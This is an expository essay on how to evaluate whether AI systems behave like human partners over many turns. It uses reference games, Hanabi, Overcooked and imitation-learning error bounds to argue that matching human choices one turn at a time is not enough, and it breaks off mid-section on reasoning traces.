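# Testing whether an AI system is a human-like partner over many turns

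## What a human-like partner is and how it has been tested

People increasingly work with AI systems over many turns. The person asks or acts, the system responds, and each step has to fit what came before. Most tests of AI systems score one answer to one question at a time. Whether a system behaves as a human partner would over a whole interaction is a separate question, and psychologists, game researchers and developers of language models (programs that produce text, such as those behind chatbots) have each worked on parts of it.

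An invented example shows the difficulty. Mara and Tom sit at separate screens and see the same twelve odd figures, and Mara has to tell Tom which one to click. The first time a certain figure comes up, she writes "the one like a man kneeling, holding a tray out in front of him", and Tom finds it. In the second round she writes "kneeling man with the tray", in the third "tray man", and in the fourth just "tray". In another game, an AI system takes Mara's place. In round one it writes that the figure has a square head turned on its corner, a large triangle for a torso and a thin parallelogram extending to the left at shoulder height, and Tom finds it. The system writes nearly the same sentence in each of the next three rounds.

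Each of these messages is accurate and gets Tom to the right figure, and a judge who saw only the one from round four would have no reason to mark it down. Read in sequence, though, the messages are odd, because a person would have noticed that Tom already knows this figure. "Tray" is a convention, a shared way of referring or acting that two partners settle on through repeated interaction, and the system never arrives at one that short. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference between real pairs. Human pairs cut their descriptions from 20 words to 6, while pairs of GPT-5 copies went from 58 to 56.

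### Human-like, human-level and taken for human

Human-likeness is how closely a system's behaviour resembles that of people. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) include in this the system's answers, the pattern of its errors, its uncertainty, and how the spread of its answers compares with the spread across a human population. They distinguish this from human-level performance, which means matching or beating people's accuracy. A program can reach human-level performance by solving equations in a way no person would, while one that makes the same mistakes as people can be more human-like despite scoring lower.

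On tests in common use, the official answers can differ widely from the answers people give. Ying and colleagues took 30 items from each of nine benchmarks, on subjects such as irony, social situations and moral permissibility, and gave them to 117 people. On average, the participants agreed with the official answer 69.7% of the time. On the benchmark that asks whether a remark is supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, which is below chance, so a system with a perfect score on it would disagree with people more often than it agreed.

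Ying and colleagues had in mind people answering questions alone. A partner's behavior should also be compared with what a person would do after the same shared history. For example, the message "Tray" is human-like in round four, when the partners have that history, but would be baffling in round one.

Behaving as people do is also different from passing for a person. To measure resemblance in behaviour, an evaluator compares records (message lengths, choices, mistakes) with those of a human-human control, meaning pairs of people doing the same task under the same conditions. To measure judged human-likeness, an evaluator asks people. In *HAL* (2026), for example, 69 participants chatted with two models side by side and picked the one that felt more human, taking a median of 3 minutes 24 seconds per decision. People can judge a system to be more human-like than its behaviour is. When Jones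 and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to write short, human-sounding descriptions, its partners took it for human 59% of the time, although these pairs still picked the right figure less often than human pairs did.

Neither measure shows how well the team does or whether anyone wants to play again. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu and colleagues (2021) had people play a cooperative card game with two AI partners, one following hand-written rules and the other trained by machine learning. Game scores did not differ statistically, but people clearly preferred the rule-based partner and generally disliked the learned one. An evaluator interested in human-likeness, team performance and partner preference therefore has to measure each one separately.

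### The tasks that recur

Hanabi, the card game in that study, is for two to five players, who see everyone's cards except their own. They work as a team to build five stacks, one per colour, each running from 1 to 5, for at most 25 points. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or gives a hint by naming a colour or number and pointing out every card in a partner's hand that matches. The team starts with eight hints and recovers one with each discard. Because hints are scarce, good players infer more from a hint than its literal meaning.

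Researchers use a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game about a shared kitchen. Two cooks put three onions in a pot to make soup, wait for it to cook, then plate and serve it. Both receive the same reward for each serving. They cannot talk, and in the narrower kitchens they get in each other's way.

In the picture-naming game, which psychologists call a repeated reference game, one player (the director) privately learns which of several strange figures is the target and describes it, and the other (the matcher) clicks on a figure. Both then learn whether the choice was right, and each figure is the target several times. *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games* (Hawkins, Frank and Goodman, 2019) traces the finding that descriptions get shorter with repetition to a 1964 study, in which players could shorten a phrase about an upside-down martini glass in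 a wire stand to "martini".

The Prisoner's Dilemma adds a conflict of interest. Two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual scoring, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, defecting earns more points whatever the other player does, but over repeated rounds a player can reward cooperation and punish defection.

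In the trust game, one player receives some money and may send any part of it to a partner. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the partner decides how much to return. When the two play repeatedly, the amounts sent and returned give a record of how far each player relies on the other.

*τ-bench* (2024) tests an AI agent on customer service. The agent talks with a simulated user, a language model that plays the customer from written instructions, and must consult and change a database while following company rules. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the test has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, and the agent passes a task if the database ends in exactly the right state and the agent's replies contain the required information. The test measures task completion over many turns, not human-likeness. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes a successor that adds telephone support, in which the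 customer can also use tools.

### Turns, histories and policies

A turn is one message or move by one partner. A player's history is everything that player has seen and done up to the current turn. In Hanabi, two partners have different histories because each sees cards that the other cannot. A policy is a player's rule for choosing an action given their history. It is written as $\pi(a \mid h)$, the probability of action $a$ after history $h$.

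A single-decision test fixes one history, often one that the test's author wrote, and scores the system's next action. In a multi-turn evaluation, the system and its partner respond to each other, so the system's early actions help determine the histories it faces later. *Socioduality* (2026) points out that a scripted dialogue may contain several turns and still provide no evidence that one response shaped the next.

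Even when every action is open to inspection, an evaluator needs to consider a player's whole policy. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) explains that the effect of a signal depends on every other situation in which the player would have sent it. Suppose one player says "red" only when the red card is ready to play, and another says it whenever a partner holds a red card. The two may give the same hint on the same turn, so an evaluator who sees only that turn cannot tell them apart. Yet the first player's hint amounts to an instruction to play the card, while the second player's only states a fact about the partner's hand.

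Researchers often build strong game policies by self-play, in which a program plays copies of itself and adjusts towards higher scores. Self-play doesn't require the program to use signals that people would understand. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) mentions Hanabi programs that came to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable. Two copies of the program play very well with this convention, but a person who joins them has no way to guess it.

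The main alternative is to imitate recorded human play. In behaviour cloning, the simplest method, researchers train a model on recorded games to predict what the person did next from the situation on the screen. The model can then serve as a human proxy, a stand-in partner for testing other programs. Carroll and colleagues recorded about sixteen games for each Overcooked kitchen, but their clones sometimes got stuck walking into each other until the researchers added a rule that made a stuck clone move at random. The clones also did not adapt to their partners, which is a serious gap in a model of a partner.

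### From Turing's test to language-model agents

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed that an interrogator exchange typed messages with a person and a machine and then say which was which. This test runs over many turns and measures how human the machine seems to the interrogator. But the interrogator is trying to identify the machine, and the two have no shared task.

Later milestones were mostly contests in chess, backgammon, poker and Go. Carroll and colleagues argue that success in such games is weak evidence that a program can be a good partner. They illustrate this with two tiny games in which the program assumes that the human will play perfectly. In the competitive game, the program would get 3 points if the human did play perfectly, but the human makes a mistake and the program gets 7. In the cooperative game, perfect play would earn 8, but the human makes a mistake and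 both get 1. A cooperative program therefore needs a fair idea of what people really do, because a partner's mistakes hurt the whole team. They add that even a win by a mixed team of humans and programs is weak evidence of partnership, because the team may have won through the program's individual skill.

Two papers in 2019 turned this into a research programme. Bard and colleagues proposed Hanabi as a challenge with two settings: a program plays either with copies of itself or with partners it has never met. The learning programs of the time did reasonably well with their copies but were unreliable with strangers. Carroll and colleagues tested programs with human partners. They recruited 60 people online, each of whom played all five kitchens with one kind of program. In three kitchens, the program trained with a clone of human play outscored those trained only with other programs, and in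 the other two it roughly tied with the best of them.

That advantage was smaller than the one in simulation. The researchers guess that people learned the programs' habits during play and worked around them, for example by staying out of a corner that a program kept carrying its soup through. If so, a good team score may reflect the human's adaptability more than the system's.

Researchers still use Hanabi. In *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) ran it with 241 people to find which measurable properties of a program are associated with people liking it as a teammate. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) compares human, rule-based and learned partners over two games each. Language models widened the range of tasks because they can converse and do not need fresh training for every game. They also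 made it easier to simulate the human side, as *τ-bench* does with its customers. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) puts real people back in the customer's role and leaves the agent and the scoring unchanged.

### Proposals to evaluate whole interactions

Several groups have argued that evaluators should score the interaction as well as the response. The most direct argument is that strong single-turn performance does not guarantee strong multi-turn performance. *Socioduality* cites this finding from MINT, a benchmark in which language models use tools and feedback across repeated turns. In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) reach a similar position by analogy with psychological testing. They argue that trust, roles and expectations build up over a conversation and that a fixed set of questions misses them.

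Another reason to test over many turns is that repeated use can cause harm. A companion chatbot's messages might all pass every content check and still, over months, leave someone reluctant to decide anything without it. An evaluator has to measure the person as well as the text to detect this, and also to find out whether a manipulative message changed anyone's mind. There is some experimental support for harm through repetition. *Socioduality* reports a 2025 study by Glickman and Sharot in which people adopted an AI system's biased judgements and repeated interaction amplified the bias. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) proposes measuring such after-effects in every evaluation where people must later act without the same help. Evaluators would test what people can do some time after the interaction and compare it with what they could have done if the interaction had gone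 differently.

*Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Interaction* (Ding and Tan, 2026) proposes three qualities to evaluate, using teaching assistants as the example. Transparency is whether the system explains its reasoning clearly, consistency is whether it behaves stably under similar conditions, and refinement is whether it responds to feedback and revises sensibly. The evidence is a single constructed exchange in which a student's program plays no sound. One model explains why variable names matter, and another says which name to check. When the student replies that this is still unclear, the first model rewords its principle and the second gives steps.

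The example supports testing refinement over multiple turns, since only the second turn reveals that the abstract model did not adjust to the student's confusion. It is a weaker argument for multi-turn evaluation in general, because the concrete model's first answer was already better. Ding and Tan also suggest that an automatic judge might rate both models as correct, but they did not run one. Consistency can be a misleading sign of human-likeness. The AI system that described the tray figure in nearly the same words every round was unlike a person because it was so consistent.

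The proposal with the most measurement behind it comes from Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Task Completion Agents are Not Ideal Collaborators*, which appeared at a conference in July 2026 as *Scaling Collaborative Effort with Agents* (2026). Their ground is that people seldom know at the outset exactly what they want. A client asks for investment advice, talks to colleagues, realises that the risk tolerance they stated was wrong, and then finds the agent unable to absorb the correction. Five cases of this kind illustrate the argument without testing it. Shen and colleagues therefore suggest plotting how useful the joint work is against how much effort the user has put in, and they derive several measures from the curve. One asks what is lost when an impatient user gives up:

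$$D@\tau = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(U^{(i)}_{k_{i,\tau}} - U^{(i)}_{K_i}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of tasks, $U^{(i)}_k$ is the quality of the work on task $i$ after round $k$, and $K_i$ is the last round. A user who tolerates $\tau$ rounds without satisfactory progress would quit at round $k_{i,\tau}$.

This was tested on travel planning, with a language model as the user. Two versions of an agent were built on Claude Sonnet 4, the second with an extra step for deciding whether to consult the user. Their best quality was almost the same, 0.680 and 0.681 on a scale from 0 to 1, so they would have scored equally on a test of the finished plan alone. With an impatient user, the first version lost 20.6% of its final quality and the second lost 34.9%.

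This shows that the course of an interaction contains information that its final result lacks. However, the experiment covered only one kind of task, and no human took part, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge, so the impatience is a model's rating of how things were going. Their measures also concern usefulness, so an agent could score well on all of them while behaving unlike any human colleague. Testing human-likeness would still require a human-human control, which this experiment did not have.

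## Why matching human choices one at a time is not enough

An evaluator with records of people working together can easily turn them into a test of human-likeness. They cut a record off at some turn, show the system everything before that point, and check whether its next move matches the person's. A high rate of agreement is not enough to show that the system is a human-like partner, because people produced every situation in the test, while a system working with a partner meets situations that it helped to produce.

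In the picture-naming game, a test item might contain Mara's first three messages about the kneeling figure, each shorter than the last, and require the system to write the fourth. The system could produce "tray" by continuing the trend, and the test would credit it for a convention that Mara and Tom had formed. In its own game, the system would have no trend to continue unless it had started one, which the system in the earlier example never did.

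### What the test samples

Write $\pi_H$ for the policy by which people choose and $\pi_S$ for the system's policy. The test consists of $N$ histories $h_i$ from human interactions, each with the action $a_i$ that the person took next. The system's agreement with people is

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\pi_S(a_i \mid h_i),$$

the average probability that the system makes the person's choice. Many evaluators use logarithms instead and report the cross-entropy:

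$$\text{cross-entropy} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln \pi_S(a_i \mid h_i).$$

Lower scores are better. A system that always predicted the person's choice correctly and with complete certainty would score 0, and one that gave 20 possible moves equal probability would score about 3.0.

Now let the system work with a partner $P$. To keep the formula short, assume that the two take turns, that both see everything, and that chance plays no part. The probability that the interaction takes one particular course over $T$ rounds is

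$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_S(a_t \mid h_t)\,\pi_P(b_t \mid h_t, a_t),$$

where $a_t$ is the system's action in round $t$ and $b_t$ is the partner's reply. Each history $h_t$ contains the system's own earlier actions and the partner's replies to them. In the test, $h_i$ contains what two people did. The agreement score therefore pins down $\pi_S$ only at histories that people tend to produce and leaves it free everywhere else. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) makes the same point about machines that learn from demonstrations: fitting an expert's actions certifies a match only around the expert's own trajectories.

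### How small differences add up

Suppose a system agrees with people on 95% of turns, and turns are independent. The chance that it agrees on all of 20 turns is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. For a 90% chance, it would need to agree on about 99.5% of turns.

Independence is a generous assumption, because one mismatch can lead to a history that no person would have produced, where the system has had no practice. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting cost can grow with the square of the length of the task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the bound as

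$$J(\pi_S) \le J(\pi_H) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

Here $J$ is a policy's expected total cost over $T$ steps, with a cost of at most 1 per step. The rate $\varepsilon$ is how often the system chooses differently from the person it imitates, measured on that person's own histories.

The bound grows with the square of $T$ because one departure from the human's choices can affect every later step. If the system first goes wrong at step $t$, then in the worst case it incurs a loss of 1 at that step and at every step left. With the same risk at every step, the extra loss is at most $\varepsilon(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1)$, which is $\varepsilon T(T+1)/2$. If all the risk falls on the first step, the total reaches $T^2\varepsilon$. For 95% agreement over 20 turns, $T^2\varepsilon$ is 20, the maximum possible loss over 20 steps. So on its own, 95% agreement doesn't guarantee anything about how a 20-turn task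 will go.

That is the worst case, and results will be better on most tasks. Ross and colleagues also cite a sequence-prediction example with a formula for the expected number of mistakes. At a 5% error rate, the system is expected to make one mistake in 20 steps if it is given the correct previous answer each time. If it has to use its own previous answers, the formula gives about six.

How fast the losses grow depends on whether a mistake can be corrected. Ross and colleagues prove a tighter bound, $J(\pi_S) \le J(\pi_H) + uT\varepsilon$, when $\varepsilon$ is measured on the histories that the system itself reaches. Here $u$ is the most that one departure can add to the total if the person takes over immediately afterwards. In conversation $u$ may be small, since Tom can ask which figure Mara means. In Hanabi a wrongly played card permanently takes away one of the team's three lives. The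 bound also suggests a better measurement, which would let the system play, stop at each turn, and ask people what they would have done.

A model can match most of the individual choices it is trained to copy and still fail at most tasks. In *Where to Look*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a model walk and turn through simulated rooms until its view matched a given picture. They trained one version by rewarding it whenever it chose the same next action as a route planner. It then agreed with the planner on 72.1% of steps but completed only 9.4% of tasks, down from 24.8% before this training. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to compounding errors, because the model had practised only in positions that the planner reached and had never learned to recover from mistakes.

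The planner was not a person, though, and there was no partner. It also gave only one route per task, so a step that differed from the planner's was not always wrong. If every mismatch had caused the episode to fail, 72.1% agreement over roughly 30 decisions per episode would have left almost no successes. Many mismatches must therefore have been harmless or repairable.

### Policies that agree until something unusual happens

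A system can make the same choice as people after every sequence of moves in a test and still follow a different rule. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a player using tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move, while another player might always cooperate. If the partner never defects, both cooperate in every round, so playing more rounds would not distinguish them.

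When the partner does defect, tit-for-tat and a player who always cooperates start making different choices in the next round. Against someone who defects in all ten rounds of a game, tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then defects, scoring 9 points to the partner's 14. The player who always cooperates scores 0 to the partner's 50.

Even one defection may not be enough to identify a policy. A third player might cooperate until the first defection and never again. This player and tit-for-tat both retaliate in the next round, so an evaluator can distinguish them only if the partner then cooperates again. An evaluator can't do this with a one-round game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, neither player would have a previous move to respond to, and in the trust game, the first player would never get to react to the amount returned.

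A single-decision test can and should include histories in which the partner defects, but it is hard to know which histories to choose. Each round of the Prisoner's Dilemma has four possible outcomes, so there are more than a trillion possible histories after 20 rounds, and a conversation has far more. Records of human interactions are a poor guide to which histories matter if the people in them got along.

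Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, found this problem in simulated robot arms. They trained several versions of a policy on an unlimited supply of demonstrations from a script that imitates human movement. The versions received the same information and differed only in how their inputs were scaled. Their errors on the demonstrations were almost indistinguishable, yet their success rates differed substantially. Park and Levine then measured each version's errors against the script's actions in the states that the version itself had reached. These errors differed between versions and tracked success better than the errors on the demonstrations did.

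### When the partner responds

In a record of humans interacting, the partner is responding to another human, and may act differently with an AI system. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) measured this in 2,040 Hanabi games between 228 people and three programs, with the program chosen at random for each game. For every card a person played, the researchers calculated the chance that it would fail, based only on the literal content of the hints and the visible cards. This figure was between 38% and 41% with all three programs.

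The share of cards that failed ranged from 14.4% to 34.4% depending on the program. It was highest with Outer, a program that chooses hints without reasoning about how the person will interpret them. Two participants supplied more than half of the human plays, but Fukushima and colleagues also found the contrast with Outer when they compared the same people across programs.

These people may not have changed how they play. Someone who always plays the card a hint points to will fail less often with a partner who points to playable cards. In other cases people do seem to change, as when the Overcooked players apparently learned a program's habits and worked around them. A fixed record doesn't capture the effect in either case, because it doesn't include the program's hints or anyone's reactions to them.

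*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) compares how AI models score on a benchmark alone with how people score when using them. The researchers tested GPT-4o and a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8b, on 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from a standard benchmark. They then gave the same questions to people, 650 in the main study, who could talk to one of the models before answering. The models alone differed in accuracy by 25 percentage points. The gap between people using GPT-4o and people using Llama was 9 points when they went straight to the model, and 5 when they first tried the question without help.

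One reason is that only 34% of the conversations went roughly as the benchmark assumes, with the user passing on the question nearly word for word, getting an answer and submitting it. Users often left out something essential. Chang and colleagues looked at over 300 conversations that ended in a wrong answer even though GPT-4o had answered the full question correctly 50 times out of 50. The model had told the user the right answer in only 36% of these. Users also sometimes picked the correct option after a wrong reply, more often with the weaker model. Across questions, accuracy without a user and accuracy with one had a correlation of only about 0.45. It would have been around 0.9 if the two had differed only by sampling noise.

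The study measured accuracy, so it supports a claim about team performance, not about human-likeness. Both models date from 2024, and the gaps might differ with current ones. But even a stronger model cannot answer a question that the user has not fully asked, unless it notices that something is missing and asks for it.

### Predicting people and playing with them

Hanabi provides the clearest comparison, because the same programs went through both kinds of test. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) released 1,858 two-player human games for programs to learn from. Each program then played 1,000 games with human proxies built from more than 100,000 recorded games. Programs that also entered a separate prediction test had to predict people's moves in games they had not seen. After each prediction, the record continued with the person's real move,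 so errors could not carry over to the next turn.

| Program | How it learned | Mean score with proxies (of 25) | Cross-entropy on human moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | Self-play with restrictions on how it may interpret a partner's moves | 21.04 | 1.33 |
| Best response to a clone | Practice with a clone of human play | 19.41 | 10.82 |
| Fictitious co-play | Practice with many self-play programs, including their earlier versions | 14.01 | 3.52 |
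| Other-play | Self-play that discourages arbitrary conventions | 13.91 | 7.81 |
| Refined clone | Imitation, then self-play with a penalty for drifting from human moves | 12.76 | 0.96 |
| Plain self-play | Practice with itself | 10.16 | 12.60 |
| Behaviour cloning | Imitation only | 2.12 | 0.86 |

The clone, trained purely to imitate people, predicted their moves best but was by far the worst partner. Its cross-entropy of 0.86 means that it typically gave the person's actual move a probability of about 42%, but its median score was 0. Off-belief learning typically gave the human move a probability of about 26% and scored much higher. Across the seven programs, the rank correlation between predicting well and scoring well is about −0.2, which is effectively no relation for so few programs.

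The rules of the challenge exaggerate the clone's collapse, because a third misplayed card reduces the score to 0 however many cards the team has already placed. Games in the released set last about 65 turns, so a clone with fairly ordinary habits could score 0 through a few bad moves in unfamiliar positions. No human game in the set scored below 13, and the median was 24, although the set favours good games. The clone's games as a whole were therefore not human-like, even though its individual moves were the most human-like of any program's.

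The best response to a clone has the opposite profile, with a cross-entropy of 10.82, far worse than blind guessing. It could still have chosen the human move half the time, because cross-entropy heavily penalizes a program that is nearly certain of one move whenever the person makes another. We should also expect low agreement from a good partner, because helping can mean doing what most people don't. If most people in an Overcooked kitchen fetch onions by the left-hand path, a cook who wants to avoid collisions should take the right-hand one.

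So the score with proxies measures compatibility with human-style play, and a program can be compatible with people without resembling them. Off-belief learning, for example, trains a program to interpret its partner's past moves as if some fixed policy had produced them. At the first level that policy is random, so a hint conveys little beyond its literal content. Each higher level assumes a partner from the level below and can infer more from a hint. The program in the challenge was from the fourth level.

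In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) compared five levels of these programs with human players. The fifth level averaged 24.16 points, while the people in their main set of games averaged 18.52. Yet none of the five levels had learned a convention characteristic of the human players, in which a hint about one card tells the partner to play a different one. When people played a card straight after a colour hint to another card, the play failed 61 percentage points less often than the literal information predicted. For the fifth-level program, the difference was 14 points. Plays of this kind, after colour or number hints, made up about 4% of the cards people played, so an average over all moves would hardly show that the convention was missing.

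The partners in the challenge were also programs, and Dizdarević and colleagues say that only play with real people can finally validate them. These proxies had the lowest cross-entropy of all (0.54) and scored 22.76, which suggests that predicting people's moves and being a good partner need not conflict. But they had learned to imitate people from 100,000 games, over fifty times as many as the entrants had seen, and then practised through self-play. Before self-play, they predicted people's moves slightly better but were less reliable players, scoring 0 in 11% to 18% of games with a copy of themselves, compared with about 0.1% afterwards.

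The same split appears in tasks without a partner. *S1CogBench* (Hou, 2026) tested small models that return one choice from a fixed list, along with some general-purpose models, on 24 psychological tasks. Three of the tasks came in two forms. In one, the model predicted a person's next choice from that person's history. In the other, it made its own choices and had to continue from their results. One of these tasks was card sorting, where the player must work out a hidden rule from being told "right" or "wrong", and the rule changes without warning.

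Nox sorted cards the most accurately of seven openly available models. It got 32.1% right, while people got 50% and guessing gives 25%. But it predicted people's choices worse than blind guessing (1.552 against 1.386, where lower is better). Minitaur, a model trained on records of psychology experiments, predicted people best but sorted only 28.2% of cards correctly. Part of this mismatch came from how the evaluator turned probabilities into actions. When Hou had every model take its most probable option, Minitaur also sorted best.

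On another task, a repeated choice between two options with uncertain rewards, Nox ranked first among the open models both at predicting people's choices and at earning rewards, so good prediction and good performance can go together. But when people had six choices left instead of one, they tried the less familiar option 10 percentage points more often, and none of the eight models that Hou compared predicted a change of more than 3 points. People explore because they have time to use what they learn. The models largely failed to predict this pattern, but their average scores concealed the failure because they predicted many of the individual choices well.

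### What single-decision tests can still do

Several moves can be equally human, so a mismatch is often not a failure, although much of the case so far treats it as one. The Hanabi proxies' top choice was the person's actual move 63% of the time, but that move was among their top two choices 82% of the time and among their top four, out of about 20, 95% of the time. A test that accepts only one move will understate how human-like a system is.

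Matching choices one at a time can also give a higher score to a less human-like system. Suppose that after some history of play, 70% of people hint and 30% discard. A system that hints 70% of the time and discards 30% of the time behaves exactly as people do, but matches a randomly chosen person only 58% of the time, since $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$. A system that always hints matches 70% of the time. If every turn were like this one, two people with identical habits would almost never make the same 20 choices in a row. The 36% figure for the system with 95% agreement is therefore hard to interpret as a measure of human-likeness without knowing how often people agree with each other.

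Cross-entropy handles this better because a system gets the best expected score by reporting the true proportions. In the 70–30 example, the best expected score is 0.61 rather than 0, so an evaluator needs answers from several people at the same history to know what a good result would be. Cross-entropy solves the problem of multiple human answers at the histories in the test, but it doesn't measure how the system behaves at histories that the test lacks.

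Single-answer tests also sometimes predict what users think. According to Li, Held and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Static and Interactive Evaluations of Large Audio Models*, popular benchmarks for text models correlate above 0.8 with ratings from users who try the models. But in their own study of models that take speech as input, which collected 7,500 votes from 484 people, none of 20 benchmarks had a rank correlation above 0.33 with users' preferences.

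The text result is compatible with *ChatBench*, because ranking a wide range of models from weak to strong is easier than predicting how much two particular models will help on a particular question. A benchmark may be enough for an evaluator who only wants to discard weak candidates. But each vote on the speech models compared two responses to one request, so we can't tell from the votes whether people would still prefer the same model after twenty turns.

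An experiment by Park and Levine also casts doubt on the compounding-errors account. In robotics, a policy that chooses a new action at every step often fails where one that commits to a sequence of movements succeeds. The usual explanation is that making fewer choices gives errors fewer chances to accumulate. Park and Levine tested a policy that chose at every step but used an observation from up to nine steps earlier. It had as many chances to go wrong as the ordinary step-by-step policy, which almost completely failed. It still did well, though not as well as committing to a sequence.

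They suggest that the demonstrations are part of the problem. A person reaching for an object follows a plan that the arm's current position doesn't reveal, so a policy given only that position cannot copy the movement properly. When they changed the script to replan at every step, the gap narrowed but did not close, so both causes may be at work. Their comparison was between two ways of controlling a robot, with scripted demonstrations, so it doesn't refute the error bound or explain the Hanabi results. It does suggest caution in diagnosing a system that matches people turn by turn but fails over a whole task, because more accurate matching may not help if the system lacks information about what its partner is trying to do.

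Single-decision tests are still cheap and exactly repeatable, unlike a study with hundreds of participants. An evaluator can run the same items on two versions of a system overnight and see what changed. The format of the items can affect how closely the results match what users achieve with a model's help. When Chang and colleagues made the models answer with a single letter, the two differed by 21 percentage points on average. When the models could answer freely, as in a chat, the difference fell to 10.

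A bad result is more informative about human-likeness than a good one. If a system behaves unlike people at histories common in human play, even after accounting for variation among people, it is not human-like there, whatever it does elsewhere. A good result doesn't show how the system behaves at other histories. Neither result establishes how well the system would do as a teammate, as the best response to a clone shows.

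These tests are also useful after a multi-turn study. The evaluator can pick the turns where a human partner got confused, changed tactics or gave up, and show a new group of people the history up to each one. With about thirty answers per turn, the evaluator can tell whether the system did something that no person would have done or just something that most people would not.

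## What reasoning traces show about a partner, and what they leave out

Two players can follow different rules and still make the same move, so an evaluator may need many turns to tell which rule each one is following. Reasoning traces, the text a language model writes while working towards a message or move, seem to offer a shortcut. Suppose a system describing figures to Tom sends the single word "tray". If the system wrote in its trace, "Tom has found this figure twice, so one word will do", it appears to be keeping track of what Tom knows. If it wrote only that the earlier messages were getting shorter, it appears to be continuing a pattern.

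Evaluators look for human-likeness in reasoning traces because people adapt to what they think their partner knows and wants, and a trace seems to show whether the system does too. But Tom usually doesn't see the trace.

### What the partner responds to

Tom responds to the words on his screen, the figure he is asked to find and how long he had to wait. If the system writes a trace $z$ before each action, its policy is

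$$\pi_S(a \mid h) = \sum_z p(z \mid h)\,p(a \mid h, z),$$

the probability of each possible trace times the probability of the action given that trace, added up over all traces. The partner's reply still follows $\pi_P(b \mid h, a)$, which has no $z$ in it. So if two systems send the same messages with the same probabilities after every shared history, Tom will have the same kinds of game with both, even if one fills its traces with thoughts about him and the other writes nothing. He would also have no grounds for judging one more human-like than the other, or for preferring to play with it again.

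Even a hidden reasoning trace can affect the user, because a long trace delays the reply. A person who waits 40 seconds for a one-word reply may conclude that something has gone wrong, so evaluators should record response times even when nobody will read the traces. Some applications also display the reasoning or a summary of it. That text is part of the system's behaviour, and evaluators should assess it too, especially since visible reasoning affects real users more than simulated ones.

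A human-like reasoning trace differs from human-like behaviour, so an evaluator needs evidence that the two occur together before using one to measure the other.

### Traces beside people thinking aloud

Psychologists have long asked people to say what they are thinking while they solve a problem, so reasoning traces can be compared with what people say. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (Borchers, Vie and Azevedo, 2026) used recordings of ten students working through chemistry problems with tutoring software. The students made 630 remarks, each followed by an attempt at a step. The researchers told GPT-4.1 to act as a novice and produce the student's next remark. In one condition it saw only the student's previous remark, and in the other it also saw the problem, the student's earlier entries and the tutor's feedback.

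The model's remarks were longer and much more polished than the students'. After a student said "Two atoms", GPT-4.1 began "Alright, let me try to lay this out step by step" and worked through most of the solution. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning and 0 means unrelated, its remarks scored only 0.16 against what the students said next, and 0.19 when it had more information about the student. Its remarks also followed from the preceding material more closely than the students' did, by 0.22 on the same scale. The extra information doubled that gap to 0.44, making the remarks less like a student's in this respect.

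GPT-4.1 also overestimated the students. They got about 36% of the steps right, but the model put their chance of success at 69% on average, and at 83% with the fuller context. Some of this overestimate came from the format of the question. When the model had to answer yes or no, it predicted success on 42% of steps, and on 56% with the fuller context.

Overestimating a partner is a fault in a tutor, who may skip an explanation the student needs. But GPT-4.1 was imitating a student, so its remarks are not the trace it would write for its own use. The sample was also narrow, with ten students working on one kind of problem. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) compared 192,000 traces from 18 models solving problems themselves with 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud. When people were getting a problem wrong, their remarks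 became incoherent and they commented more on what they did and did not know, while the models' wrong traces stayed highly coherent.

Readers used to human speech will therefore tend to trust a model's trace too much, because it lacks the stumbling that would make them doubt a person. But neither comparison involved a partner. A system with an inhumanly tidy trace could still send Tom exactly what Mara would have sent. Training the system to hesitate in its trace would make the trace more human-like but might not help Tom at all.

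### Weighing evidence and gathering it

Longer reasoning can also change some parts of a system's behaviour more than others. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), Guiomar, Torre and colleagues had people and models play a game with four buttons. One button lights up red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with up to three buttons blocked in any round, and then names the one that favours red. Forty-six people played 100 games each.

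The researchers separated two ways of losing. Let $V^*$ be the success rate of a player who does everything optimally, $V_A$ the actual player's success rate, and $V_{\text{ideal}}$ the rate that the same player would have reached by drawing the best conclusion from the evidence they collected. Then

$$V^* - V_A = (V^* - V_{\text{ideal}}) + (V_{\text{ideal}} - V_A).$$

The first bracket is the cost of pressing the wrong buttons, and the second is the cost of drawing the wrong conclusion.

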